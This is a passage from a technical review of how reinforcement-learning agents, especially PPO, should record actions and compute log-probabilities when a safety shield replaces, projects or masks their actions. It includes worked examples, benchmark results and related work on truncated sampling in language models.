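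Li and colleagues attribute PPO's mixed record to the choice of denominator in the importance ratio. With a denominator computed from the weights that sampled the text, the ratio includes the effect of old weights but not of rounding. It includes neither effect if the denominator comes from the trainer's weights just before each batch. They tested the second choice with a sampler that kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps, and PPO's test accuracy fell to zero, against 46.5 per cent for on-policy training. Their own method takes the denominator from the sampler's weights, centres the scores, and refreshes the sampler when the ratios become too uneven. It prevented the collapse and reached 31.7 per cent, about the same as importance weights with centring (32.0), but did not recover all the accuracy lost to old data.

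Larger training systems already use these corrections. *s$^3$* (2026) combines score centring with a mask for extreme ratios and lets the sampler run up to four updates behind the trainer. *Sampler Replay* (2026) proves that full score centring has the same gradient as substituting the sampler's logits in the trainer's loss. Engineers can also reduce the mismatch at its source by matching the low-level code in both programs and using the same 16-bit number format throughout (*FP8-RL*, 2026).

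An inference engine normally gives every token some probability, so importance weights can in principle recover the trainer's objective. They cannot do so with a shield, because the actions it blocks are never executed and so are missing from the data. However, a learner that records the actions the policy proposes does not need importance weights as long as the shield stays in place.

Marek and Ryabinin argue that drift compounds in language models because the trainer moves towards a distorted copy of itself, which then receives the new weights and distorts them again. In the three-action example, by contrast, imitating the shield moves probability from C to B, so the shield overrides the agent less often. The mismatch disappears once the agent stops proposing C. If the imitation term has a negative weight, the agent moves away from the shield's replacements, so overrides become more frequent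 and the mismatch grows.

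## What happened when PPO was trained with each record?

In the one benchmark that appears to have trained PPO with all four records, recording the executed action gave the worst results on the harder of two tasks. Krasowski and colleagues found that the shield still had to override PPO agents trained this way on 68 to 86 per cent of steps. Recording the executed action made little difference to three off-policy algorithms. The theory predicts this kind of pattern, but the failure was more severe than the bias alone would explain. PPO with continuous actions also learned poorly from the correct record.

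### The benchmark

In the pendulum task, the agent applies a torque to keep an inverted pendulum upright. In the quadrotor task, the agent controls two inputs to keep a simulated drone hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone moves only in a vertical plane, and six numbers describe its state. Krasowski and colleagues treat the quadrotor as their main test because it is more complex and shows the differences between the methods more clearly.

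The experiments used a precomputed set of states from which some safe action always exists. The shield accepted an action only if every state it could lead to, under any disturbance, was in that set. Replacement, projection and masking all used the same set, so differences between them do not come from one shield being stricter. The experiments tested replacement with both a random draw from the safe actions and a failsafe controller.

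They trained PPO in two versions, one with discrete and one with continuous actions. They also trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which has discrete actions, and two methods for continuous actions, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC). DQN, TD3 and SAC learn action values from a replay buffer and never compute the score of a stored action. Each algorithm had 12 configurations per task, which covered every shield, every record and an unshielded baseline. With ten random seeds per configuration, this made 1,200 training runs, each lasting 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the quadrotor.

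Krasowski and colleagues tested all four records only with projection and random replacement. For failsafe replacement, they left out the two records that would have stored the failsafe controller's action, because that action may not belong to the discrete action set. With discrete masking, the records can't be compared because the proposed and executed actions are the same.

### Random replacement on the quadrotor

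The table shows the average reward and override rate over 30 episodes after training, with the shield still active. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 / 0.02 | −0.11 / 0.00 | −0.42 / 0.82 | −0.38 / 0.32 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 / 0.23 | −0.28 / 0.10 | −0.43 / 0.86 | −0.36 / 0.41 |
| TD3 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.21 / 0.13 | −0.18 / 0.07 | −0.21 / 0.06 |
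| DQN | −0.05 / 0.00 | −0.06 / 0.00 | −0.07 / 0.01 | −0.07 / 0.00 |
| SAC | −0.15 / 0.05 | −0.15 / 0.05 | −0.15 / 0.05 | −0.16 / 0.05 |

The paper's formula for the quadrotor's reward gives values between 0 and 1, but every reported deployment reward lies between −1 and 0, so the program probably subtracted 1. If so, a reward of −0.13 corresponds to a distance of about 0.14 from the target state, and −0.42 to about 0.54. This distance combines position, speed and tilt.

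The effect is clearest in discrete PPO. Agents that recorded their proposals hovered well and almost never triggered the shield, even without a penalty. Agents that recorded the executed action triggered it on four steps out of five. Their rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.02, compared with 0.16 for the agents that recorded proposals, so they failed in much the same way each time.

Whether these gaps could be due to chance depends on what the standard deviations measure, which is unclear because the table's caption doesn't specify whether the 30 episodes are per seed or in total. If the standard deviations measure variation between the ten runs, the gap of 0.29 for discrete PPO is nearly six standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, while the gap of 0.04 for continuous PPO is only about two.

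A second test compares the "both" record with the penalised one, which isolates the effect of the extra entries for executed actions. These entries lowered discrete PPO's reward from −0.11 to −0.38 and continuous PPO's from −0.28 to −0.36. With projection, the reward fell from −0.24 to −0.35 for discrete PPO and from −0.33 to −0.39 for continuous PPO. No off-policy algorithm lost more than 0.01 under either shield, allowing for rounding.

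### Projection and the pendulum

PPO did not benefit from recording the executed action under projection, although the five-algorithm training curves showed a benefit. In deployment on the quadrotor, both versions of PPO scored −0.44 when trained with the executed action, against −0.31 (continuous) and −0.34 (discrete) with the proposed action. The three off-policy algorithms did slightly better with the executed action: TD3 scored −0.21 instead of −0.25, DQN −0.06 instead of −0.09, and SAC −0.19 instead of −0.20. PPO's losses were larger than these gains, so the five-algorithm average was −0.27 with the executed action and −0.24 with the proposed one.

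The largest gap was on the pendulum, the easier task. With projection, continuous PPO scored −1.14 when it recorded the executed action and −0.06 when it recorded the proposed one, with override rates of 0.76 and zero respectively. Discrete PPO showed a smaller gap, −0.52 against −0.15. Pendulum rewards use a different scale from the quadrotor's, so the two are not comparable.

One possible cause is the critic's early error, which steers an agent away from the shield's actions when returns are negative. The pendulum's rewards are never positive, so a Gaussian policy whose mean lies outside the safe range could drift further out. Krasowski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

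Random replacement did far less damage on the pendulum. Continuous PPO scored −0.13 when trained with the executed action and about −0.07 with the proposed one, while discrete PPO scored −0.09 with either. Once trained, the agents almost never triggered the shield in these runs, so the records hardly differed by that point. The extra entries in the "both" record did no visible harm either.

### Continuous PPO on the quadrotor

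Continuous PPO reached only −0.39 with random replacement when it stored its proposals, barely better than when it stored the executed action. This suggests that the record isn't the only factor. The "both" record did slightly better at −0.36, although it contains biased entries. The fair comparison for "both" is the penalised record, which reached −0.28, but the poor result for plain proposals still needs an explanation.

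Continuous PPO struggled on this task whatever it recorded, which partly explains the results. Without a shield it scored −0.86 and violated the safety rule at a rate of 0.94, whereas unshielded discrete PPO scored −0.11 with no violations in deployment. Continuous masking, which never overrides a proposed action, scored −0.43. The version Krasowski and colleagues devised handles only box-shaped safe sets with the same centre as the full action range, so it may have ruled out many safe actions. Even a correct gradient estimate can be too noisy to learn from in 200,000 steps, and when no record leads to good performance, the benchmark can't show much difference between records.

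The results for TD3 and SAC with a shield show that the continuous task was learnable. Both failed without a shield, at −0.90 and −0.88, but reached −0.19 and −0.15 with random replacement when the proposed actions were recorded. They trained for the same number of steps as PPO but could reuse old data.

The type of replacement also mattered, but its effect differed between continuous and discrete PPO. With plain proposals recorded, continuous PPO did best with the failsafe controller (−0.27), followed by projection (−0.31) and random replacement (−0.39). Random replacement might have come last because it adds noise, since the same unsafe proposal leads to a different action each time. But discrete PPO did best with random replacement (−0.13) and scored −0.34 with each of the others.

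A lower override rate also did not always come with a higher reward. The "both" agents triggered the shield on 41 per cent of steps, compared with 23 per cent for the plain-proposal agents, but earned more. In the continuous PPO runs with the failsafe controller, adding a penalty cut the override rate from 0.27 to 0.08, but the agents hovered slightly worse, with the reward falling from −0.27 to −0.31.

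### How much of the failure the bias explains

A variation on the three-action example may explain why discrete PPO learned to avoid overrides without a penalty. Let A earn 1 and B earn 0, as in case 1, but let the shield replace C with A or B at random. Suppose the agent has learned to prefer A to B, and proposes A, B and C with probabilities 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. Proposing C now earns 0.5 on average, less than the agent's overall return of 0.7, so the correct gradient lowers C's logit by 0.10. As the agent's own choices improve, a random safe action becomes worse by comparison, and the pressure against unsafe proposals grows.

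With an exact baseline, training on the executed-action record leaves C's logit unchanged. It raises A's logit by more than the correct gradient does (0.21 instead of 0.135), so C's probability still falls, at about three quarters of the correct rate. An agent with a separate logit for each action would therefore learn to avoid C, but more slowly. But the trained quadrotor agents still triggered the shield on 82 per cent of steps, so something must have made the bias worse.

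One possible explanation is the neural network, whose shared parameters can make the biased update lower the return. Another is PPO's importance ratio. Krasowski and colleagues define each record as a state, an action, a next state and a reward, so it is unclear which log-probability their program stored with an executed action. For the quadrotor, they clipped the ratio at 0.9 and 1.1 and made 30 passes over each batch of 512 steps. If the program stored the proposal's log-probability, the ratio would have started outside that range on most overridden steps, and clipping would have distorted the updates further. The code is public, so logging the ratio on overridden steps would show whether this happened.

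The benchmark gives good evidence that storing the executed action can badly harm PPO's training, because it compares the records with the task, shield and settings unchanged. The evidence about why this happens is weaker, because it comes from comparing PPO with algorithms that differ in much more than being off-policy. They learn action values, reuse old data and, in TD3's case, have a deterministic policy.

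In some runs, the choice of record also made little difference because the shield rarely intervened. DQN with random replacement triggered the shield on at most 1 per cent of steps after training, so its four records were nearly the same by then. SAC with projection is more informative because the shield overrode it on about half of all steps, yet its reward stayed between −0.19 and −0.20 whichever record it used.

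Each algorithm used a single set of hyperparameters per task. A smaller learning rate or fewer passes over each batch might have reduced the damage from recording the executed action, and other settings might have let continuous PPO learn from its proposals. Both tasks are low-dimensional. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems because engineers often plan with simplified models and treat the remaining error as a disturbance. They also call for tests on more complex benchmarks.

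No run used the executed action with its true probability under the policy and shield together, so the best evidence for that remedy is still Fujita and Maeda's work on clipped actions.

### Later experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained PPO, or a similar on-policy method, under one shield while varying only which action was recorded. Several papers instead record the proposed action on theoretical grounds. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight, with a shield that looks several steps ahead and changes each unsafe action as little as possible. They state that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, and refer to Krasowski and colleagues for the comparison.

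Agents trained with the shield, a penalty on corrections and safe starting states reached an average return of 214 out of a possible 250. Agents trained without any of these reached 200 when the shield was added for evaluation. The share of training steps that broke a constraint fell from 83 to 0.2 per cent. This confirms that PPO can learn well from its own proposed actions under projection. The experiments varied the shield, the penalty and the starting states, but did not vary which action was recorded.

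*FAITH* (2026) likewise computes PPO's importance ratios from proposed actions and takes the returns from shielded episodes. When the shield was added only after training, the agent's return dropped because the policy had not adapted to it. This result concerns only whether to train with the shield.

*BALLAST* (2026) gives the most explicit warning against storing the shield's fallback action. It uses a shielded PPO agent to defend industrial control systems by changing their configuration, and it stores the sampled action with its log-probability and a penalty. The paper argues that storing the fallback instead would be "natural but incorrect" because the agent would learn that the safe default is bad.

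The three-action example shows this when the penalty is large. In case 2, B earns 1, A earns 0, and the shield replaces C with B. Suppose each override carries a penalty of 2, so that proposing C earns −1. With an exact baseline, the correct gradient for A, B and C is (0.09, 0.26, −0.35), which strongly favours B over C. If the learner stores B with the penalised reward, the update becomes (0.09, −0.09, 0). The override penalty is attributed to B, so the update shifts probability from B to A, which earns nothing. Krasowski and colleagues did not test this combination, since their executed-action entries carry no penalty.

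The nearest recent experiment, in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026), trained SAC to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a projection shield and a penalty on corrections. None of ten runs stalled when the critic learned from proposed actions, and one of ten stalled when it learned from executed actions, a difference too small to rank the two. The penalty mattered more. Without it, four of ten runs stalled even when the critic learned from proposed actions. Those four ended with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136.

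Faster training was another reason they preferred the proposal. Training a critic on executed actions requires computing the shield's output for every action used in the critic's targets, and solving that optimisation problem each time made training about six times slower. Kushwaha and Biron also trained PPO through the same shield. On the pole-balancing tasks, it reached returns of 136 and 138 without a violation, against 137 and 141 for unshielded PPO, but their main results include only one shielded version of PPO. Markgraf and colleagues compared treating the projection as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, which is different from changing the record.

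## Does letting the agent choose only among safe actions avoid the problem?

Masking avoids the problem as long as the same restricted distribution is used to choose actions and to compute their log-probabilities. The agent never proposes an unsafe action, so the action it proposes is always the one executed and recorded. If a program applies the mask when sampling but not when learning, the log-probabilities no longer match the distribution the actions came from, though this mismatch is milder than the one caused by replacement.

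### The masked policy

Let $Z_\theta(s)$ be the total probability that the agent's original policy gives to the safe actions in state $s$. The masked policy sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and divides the others by $Z_\theta(s)$, so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^m_\theta(b \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid s)}{Z_\theta(s)} \quad \text{for safe } b.$$

In the three-action example $Z$ is 0.5, and the probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) become (0.6, 0.4, 0). With a softmax policy, a program usually does this by replacing the logit of each unsafe action with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$. The score of the masked policy is

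$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^m_\theta(b \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(s).$$

This gives a score of (0.4, −0.4, 0) for A and (−0.6, 0.6, 0) for B. The scores average to zero when weighted by the actions' probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, so a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. In case 1, where only A earns a reward, the return is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.24, −0.24, 0). In case 2, where only B earns one, the return is 0.4 and its gradient is (−0.24, 0.24, 0). The returns under replacement were 0.3 and 0.7 because the shield gave all of C's probability to B, whereas masking divides it between A and B in proportion to their probabilities.

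*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that this is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy. The argument holds only if the set of safe actions depends on the state and not on $\theta$.

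PPO's importance ratio is also correct if its numerator and denominator both use the mask that applied when the agent acted. The safest way to ensure this is to store the mask with each step. Recomputing the mask later works only if the shield is a fixed function of the stored observation, so it doesn't work for shields that have memory or that change during training.

*PGFS++* (Zhang, James and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice in a program that improves drug-like molecules. The agent first picks a chemical reaction and then, if the reaction needs one, a second ingredient. The program records which reactions and ingredients were admissible at each step in the batch, and reuses those lists when it recomputes the log-probabilities for the ratio. The number of admissible ingredients varies from step to step, but at each step both policies in the ratio choose from the same set.

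### Sampling with the mask and learning without it

The classic error is to sample from the masked policy but compute the scores from the original one, which Huang and Ontañón call naive invalid action masking. The learner then omits the term $-\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(s)$. In the example,

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = (0.3,\ 0.2,\ -0.5),$$

which is the direction that makes the original policy more likely to propose a safe action. It is also the average score of the recorded actions, which should be zero.

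This omission does less damage than recording the executed action after a replacement. The missing term is the same for every action in a given state, so its average effect depends only on how far the baseline $v(s)$ is from the masked policy's true value $V^m(s)$:

$$\text{expected update} = \text{correct gradient} + \big[V^m(s) - v(s)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(s).$$

| | Correct gradient | Unmasked scores, no baseline | Unmasked scores, exact baseline |
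|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (A earns 1, B earns 0) | (0.24, −0.24, 0) | (0.42, −0.12, −0.30) | (0.24, −0.24, 0) |
| Case 2 (A earns 0, B earns 1) | (−0.24, 0.24, 0) | (−0.12, 0.32, −0.20) | (−0.24, 0.24, 0) |

With an exact baseline, the error averages to zero unless the shield replaces the agent's action. A replacement prevents this because the score the learner uses then differs from the correct one by an amount that depends on which action the agent proposed.

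With an untrained critic, the sign of the returns matters, as it does when the learner records executed actions. The agent learns to propose safe actions when returns are positive and unsafe ones when they are negative. If A earns −1 and B earns −2 and the critic predicts zero, the correct gradient is again (0.24, −0.24, 0), but unmasked scores give (−0.18, −0.52, 0.70). The mask still stops C from being executed, but the original policy becomes more likely to choose it, which increases the mismatch with the masked policy.

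Unmasked scores also make the estimate noisier, even with an exact baseline. In case 1, the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, is 0.101 with unmasked scores and 0.019 with masked ones.

In PPO, the unmasked ratio equals the masked ratio multiplied by $Z_{\text{new}}/Z_{\text{old}}$, so the two are equal before the first update but can differ afterwards. Suppose an update changes the original probabilities to (0.42, 0.28, 0.30). The masked policy is still (0.6, 0.4, 0), so behaviour has not changed, but the unmasked ratio is 1.4 for both A and B. With the usual limit of 1.2, PPO's clipping would then remove the gradient from every sample with a positive advantage. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) states that masking leaves PPO's ratio unchanged, but its argument leaves out the renormalisation.

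If the program stores the masked log-probability when it samples but computes the unmasked one when it learns, the ratio starts at $Z$ (0.5 here). Checking that every ratio is 1 before the first update catches this error, but not the error of using unmasked probabilities in both places.

### Resampling until an action is safe

Some shields reject unsafe actions and have the agent resample until it draws a safe one. The accepted action follows exactly the masked policy's distribution, since A and B still appear in the ratio 0.3 to 0.2. A learner that stores the accepted action with its log-probability under the unmasked policy therefore makes the same error as in naive masking.

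The obvious correction is to divide by $Z$, but this requires the shield's verdict on every action. Another correction uses only the draws that the agent has already made. If the learner treats the whole sequence of draws as the agent's choice, it can add up the scores of all of them, including the rejected ones. In the example, the agent draws C once on average before each safe action. The score of A plus that of one rejected C is

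$$(0.7, -0.2, -0.5) + (-0.3, -0.2, 0.5) = (0.4, -0.4, 0),$$

which is exactly the masked score of A. The number of rejections varies, so the sum is correct only on average and has more variance. In PPO the ratio for the step becomes the product of the ratios for all its draws.

### Evidence from games and traffic lights

Huang and Ontañón tested these variants with PPO in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. A worker earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for returning it to base, and a game lasted at most 200 steps. At each step the agent selected a unit on the map to command. Usually only two units were available, so a random choice was valid 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35 per cent of the time on the largest. The mask covered the choice of unit and attack target, but other parts of a command could still be invalid.

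They compared correct masking, naive masking, and penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for invalid actions. They also trained agents with correct masking and then tested them without the mask. Each configuration had four random seeds and 500,000 training steps. The table shows the average return over the last ten episodes and, in brackets, the share of training needed to exceed a return of 40.

| Map | Correct masking | Naive masking | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
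|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 (9%) | 59.6 (12%) | 40.0 (14%) | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (14%) | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (31%) | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 (18%) | 38.5 (49%) | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Naive masking reached similar returns but learned more slowly as the maps grew. On the smallest map, it scored higher because the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. Naive masking may have avoided failure because rewards in this task are never negative, so, by the analysis above, an undertrained critic pushes the agent towards valid actions. A task with negative rewards would be a harder test.

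Huang and Ontañón also found that the KL divergence between successive policies was far higher with naive masking than in any other experiment, and they warn that such abrupt changes could hurt performance on harder tasks. Some of this divergence may not have affected behaviour, since an unmasked log-probability changes whenever probability moves between valid and invalid actions.

The penalty results show that a correct gradient isn't enough for the agent to learn well. With a penalty of zero, an invalid action does nothing. This resembles a shield that replaces every unsafe action with waiting, while the learner records the action it proposed. The expected gradient is correct, but on the largest map about 198 actions per game selected an invalid unit, and the agent had almost no rewards to learn from. With masking, the agent found its first reward within the first 0.1 per cent of training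 on every map.

Müller and Sabatelli compared masking with replacement more directly, in a simulation of an intersection in the German town of Lemgo. The agent chose among eight traffic-light phases, but safety rules limited which phase could follow which, and when. One set of PPO agents had a safety layer that replaced an illegal choice with staying in the current phase or, if its time was up, moving to the next. The other set chose only among legal phases.

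All five masked agents reached a training reward of about −1,800. Three of the five agents with the safety layer did too, but the other two got stuck at around −3,000. The masked agents also learned faster. Three of them passed −2,000 within about 2.4 million steps, while three agents with the safety layer took about 4.3 million. In a separate evaluation, the best three masked agents averaged −707 and the best three with the safety layer averaged −749, but pedestrians waited longer with masking (18.7 seconds instead of 14.1).

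Müller and Sabatelli attribute the advantage to more efficient exploration, since the agent has fewer actions to choose from. With five runs per method, the difference in how many runs got stuck could easily be due to chance. The masked agents' rewards also fell sharply early in training, and the paper does not explain why.

### Shields that work with probabilities

A mask treats each action as either safe or unsafe, but a shield that relies on noisy sensors may only be able to estimate a probability. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use that probability as a weight. If $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ is safe, the shielded policy is

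$$\pi^+_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\; \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\; \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}.$$

The denominator corresponds to $Z$ and is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. If every estimate is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary masking.

Suppose that in the three-action example A and B are certainly safe and C is safe with probability 0.2. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing these by their sum, 0.6, gives a shielded policy of about (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). The chance that the executed action is safe rises from 0.6 to about 0.87. Yang and colleagues prove that this reweighting never makes a policy less safe according to the shield's estimates.

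The estimates come from a short logic program whose facts have probabilities. In a driving example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The program's calculations are differentiable, so the learner can compute the gradient of $\log \pi^+_\theta$, including the denominator, which avoids the error of naive masking.

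An agent that sometimes takes risky actions can still learn to favour them if they earn high rewards. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second loss, $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$, which penalises the shielded policy whenever its probability of a safe action is below 1. They say a major advantage of their method is that the agent can learn about unsafe actions without executing them. This advantage depends on the safety estimates being uncertain. When every estimate is 0 or 1, the shielded policy is always safe, the loss is zero, and a forbidden action gets no learning signal through its own logit.

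The experiments used two grid games and a car-racing game, with two configurations of each and five random seeds. The main baseline was a shield that has the agent resample until it draws a safe action, while the learner uses plain log-probabilities. Yang and colleagues name this baseline after Hunt and colleagues' method, but that method records the agent's proposed actions, so the comparison tests only resampling.

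With perfect sensors, the probabilistic shield had 25.7 per cent fewer violations than resampling and 50.2 per cent fewer than unshielded PPO. Its returns were 4.8 and 0.5 per cent higher, respectively. With noisy sensors that were more than 99 per cent accurate, the reductions in violations were similar (24.5 and 51.3 per cent).

The method also adds the safety loss, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from using the right log-probability. With perfect sensors, the full method had 10.8 per cent fewer violations than a version without that loss. This is less than half of its lead over resampling, so the loss probably explains only part of the improvement. In car racing, resampling caused 18 per cent more violations than PPO without a shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia. The shield therefore misjudged which actions were safe,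 and changing the log-probability cannot correct that error.

Looking further ahead helps, but computation time grows quickly. In one of the grid games, extending the shield's lookahead from one step to three reduced normalised violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and slightly raised the return. The time to evaluate the logic program grew from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and reached 27 seconds with a fourth step.

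*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* extends this method with a cheaper way to account for later consequences. The agent chooses among options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The probability that an option $o$ is safe is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps,

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

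where $T_o$ is the number of steps the option lasts. Three steps that are each 90 per cent safe make an option that is about 73 per cent safe. The shield then reweights options just as the earlier method reweights single actions.

A separate safety critic learns these probabilities from experience, so the designer needs no model of the environment. After each step, the critic moves its estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option. If the critic keeps learning while the policy trains, the weights change, so PPO should store them with each decision, as it would store a mask.

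The tests used PPO on two simulated city maps, with four hand-written options and ten random seeds. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous action 30 per cent of the time, regardless of what the agent chose. On this map, option shielding had 98 per cent fewer violations than step-by-step shielding when the safety critic was trained beforehand, and 75 per cent fewer when the critic learned alongside the policy. Both methods solved the task almost optimally. On the larger map, agents with step-by-step shielding had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Unshielded agents with options did learn to reach it, so comparing the two shielding methods on this map mixes the benefit of better safety estimates with the benefit of planning in larger units.

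### Masking continuous actions

A continuous policy has infinitely many actions, so a mask can't list the disallowed ones and set their probabilities to zero. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three ways to confine such a policy to a convex set of allowed actions.

The ray mask shrinks the full action range onto the safe set. It moves the agent's choice straight towards the centre of the safe set, scaling its distance from the centre by the ratio of the safe range to the full range in that direction. If a car can steer by up to 30 degrees either way but only 10 degrees either way is safe, a choice of 15 becomes 5. Different choices always lead to different executed actions, so the learner can use the score of the original choice, as it can with tanh.

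The generator mask works with zonotopes, the shapes produced by applying a linear map to a cube. The agent chooses a point $a$ in the cube and the program executes $c + Ga$, where $c$ is the centre of the safe set and $G$ is a matrix. If the choice is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the executed action is Gaussian with mean $c + G\mu$ and covariance $G\Sigma G^\top$. The cube often has more dimensions than the action, and then many choices lead to the same executed action. This is action aliasing again, but the executed action's true density has a simple formula that the learner can differentiate.

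The distributional mask is the direct counterpart of discrete masking. It sets the density to zero outside the safe set $\mathcal{S}$ and rescales the rest:

$$\pi^m_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\int_{\mathcal{S}} \pi_\theta(\tilde a \mid s)\, d\tilde a} \quad \text{for } a \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The gradient of the integral, $Z_\theta(s)$, is intractable for zonotopes, so Stolz and colleagues treated the integral as a constant, which amounts to naive masking. They acknowledge that this introduces an off-policy bias and suggest the bias may explain the method's slightly worse convergence.

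They trained PPO on four tasks with ten random seeds each. In the seeker task, the agent must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In the walker task, a simulated robot's joints must stay within a total power limit. The replacement shield was part of the environment and drew a random safe action. The table shows average returns after training.

| Task | Safe share of actions | No shield | Replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
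|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker | about 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

Masking did far better than replacement on the seeker and walker tasks but about the same on the two quadrotors. From the seeker and quadrotor results, Stolz and colleagues infer that masking beats replacement when the safe set is not too small. But the walker has the smallest safe set, and masking still beat replacement there by a wide margin. The walker also has six action dimensions and the same limit in every state, so the size of the safe set may not be what matters. Continuous masking did poorly in Krasowski and colleagues' earlier quadrotor benchmark, but that mask could represent only box-shaped sets.

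In a follow-up, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) tested the effect of the missing term. They always sampled from the truncated distribution, but computed log-probabilities and entropies either with the normalising integral or from the original Gaussian. They calculated the integral exactly for box-shaped safe sets and approximated more general safe sets by boxes. For each setting, they trained PPO and SAC ten times on two- and three-dimensional seeker tasks and a quadrotor task.

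On both seeker tasks, agents that used the original Gaussian's values struggled or failed to learn with every algorithm. On the quadrotor with box-shaped sets, PPO had the highest returns with exact values, but it failed after some early progress with the original ones. The exception was PPO on the quadrotor with more general shapes, where the original values did slightly better than the approximations.

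The failures were much worse than those of naive masking in μRTS, perhaps because Gaussian scores can be large. Suppose the safe range lies between two and three standard deviations above the policy's mean. Under the original Gaussian, every safe action then has a score for the mean between 2 and 3 in units of $1/\sigma$, with an average of about 2.3. The correct score averages zero and is typically about 0.25 in size. Even with an exact baseline, the learner multiplies the noise in each return by a score about nine times too large.

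Stolz and colleagues give two explanations. They argue that a gradient without the integral may point in the wrong direction, which is true when the critic is inaccurate. They also suggest that safe actions with a very low original probability produce small gradients. With a Gaussian policy, such actions produce large gradients, because the score grows as an action moves away from the mean.

Sampling a safe action can also be difficult. In the same example, the safe range holds only 2.1 per cent of the Gaussian's probability, so resampling would need about 47 draws per step on average. If 100 draws produce no safe action, the follow-up switches to a random walk inside the safe set, which is slower but finishes in a predictable time.

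### Sampling masks in language models

Language models have a similar issue when a program restricts which tokens they may produce. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the two most familiar rules. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $p$ is 0.75, top-p keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375.

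Truncated sampling is useful in reinforcement learning because it keeps very improbable tokens out of the training data. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that if the sampler chooses from a truncated set while the trainer computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the two policies have different action spaces, which breaks importance sampling and destabilises training. DeepSeek's solution, Keep Sampling Mask, stores the set of permitted tokens at each position and applies it to the new policy during training. The company found that combining Keep Sampling Mask with top-p sampling preserved the model's language consistency, but the report gives no figures for training without the mask.

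In the three-token example, a ratio with a full-vocabulary numerator and a truncated denominator starts at 0.8. A higher threshold reduces the error per token, but the error accumulates when a correction multiplies the ratios over a whole response. If the permitted tokens hold 98 per cent of the probability on average, the product after 100 tokens is about 0.13.

A top-p mask also differs from a safety mask in that it depends on the model's own probabilities. Storing the mask makes the ratio consistent for one batch, but the gradient doesn't reflect how an update will change the set of permitted tokens in the next batch. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier method that took the top-p set from an older copy of the policy and refreshed that copy only at intervals, so the rule for choosing permitted tokens stayed fixed between refreshes.

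### What masking costs

Checking every action at every step can be impractical in large action spaces. Huang and Ontañón report that the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 discrete actions, and that listing every combination on their own largest map would have produced about three billion. They instead treated each command as eight separate choices and masked two of them. This left invalid combinations possible, which would be unacceptable for a safety rule.

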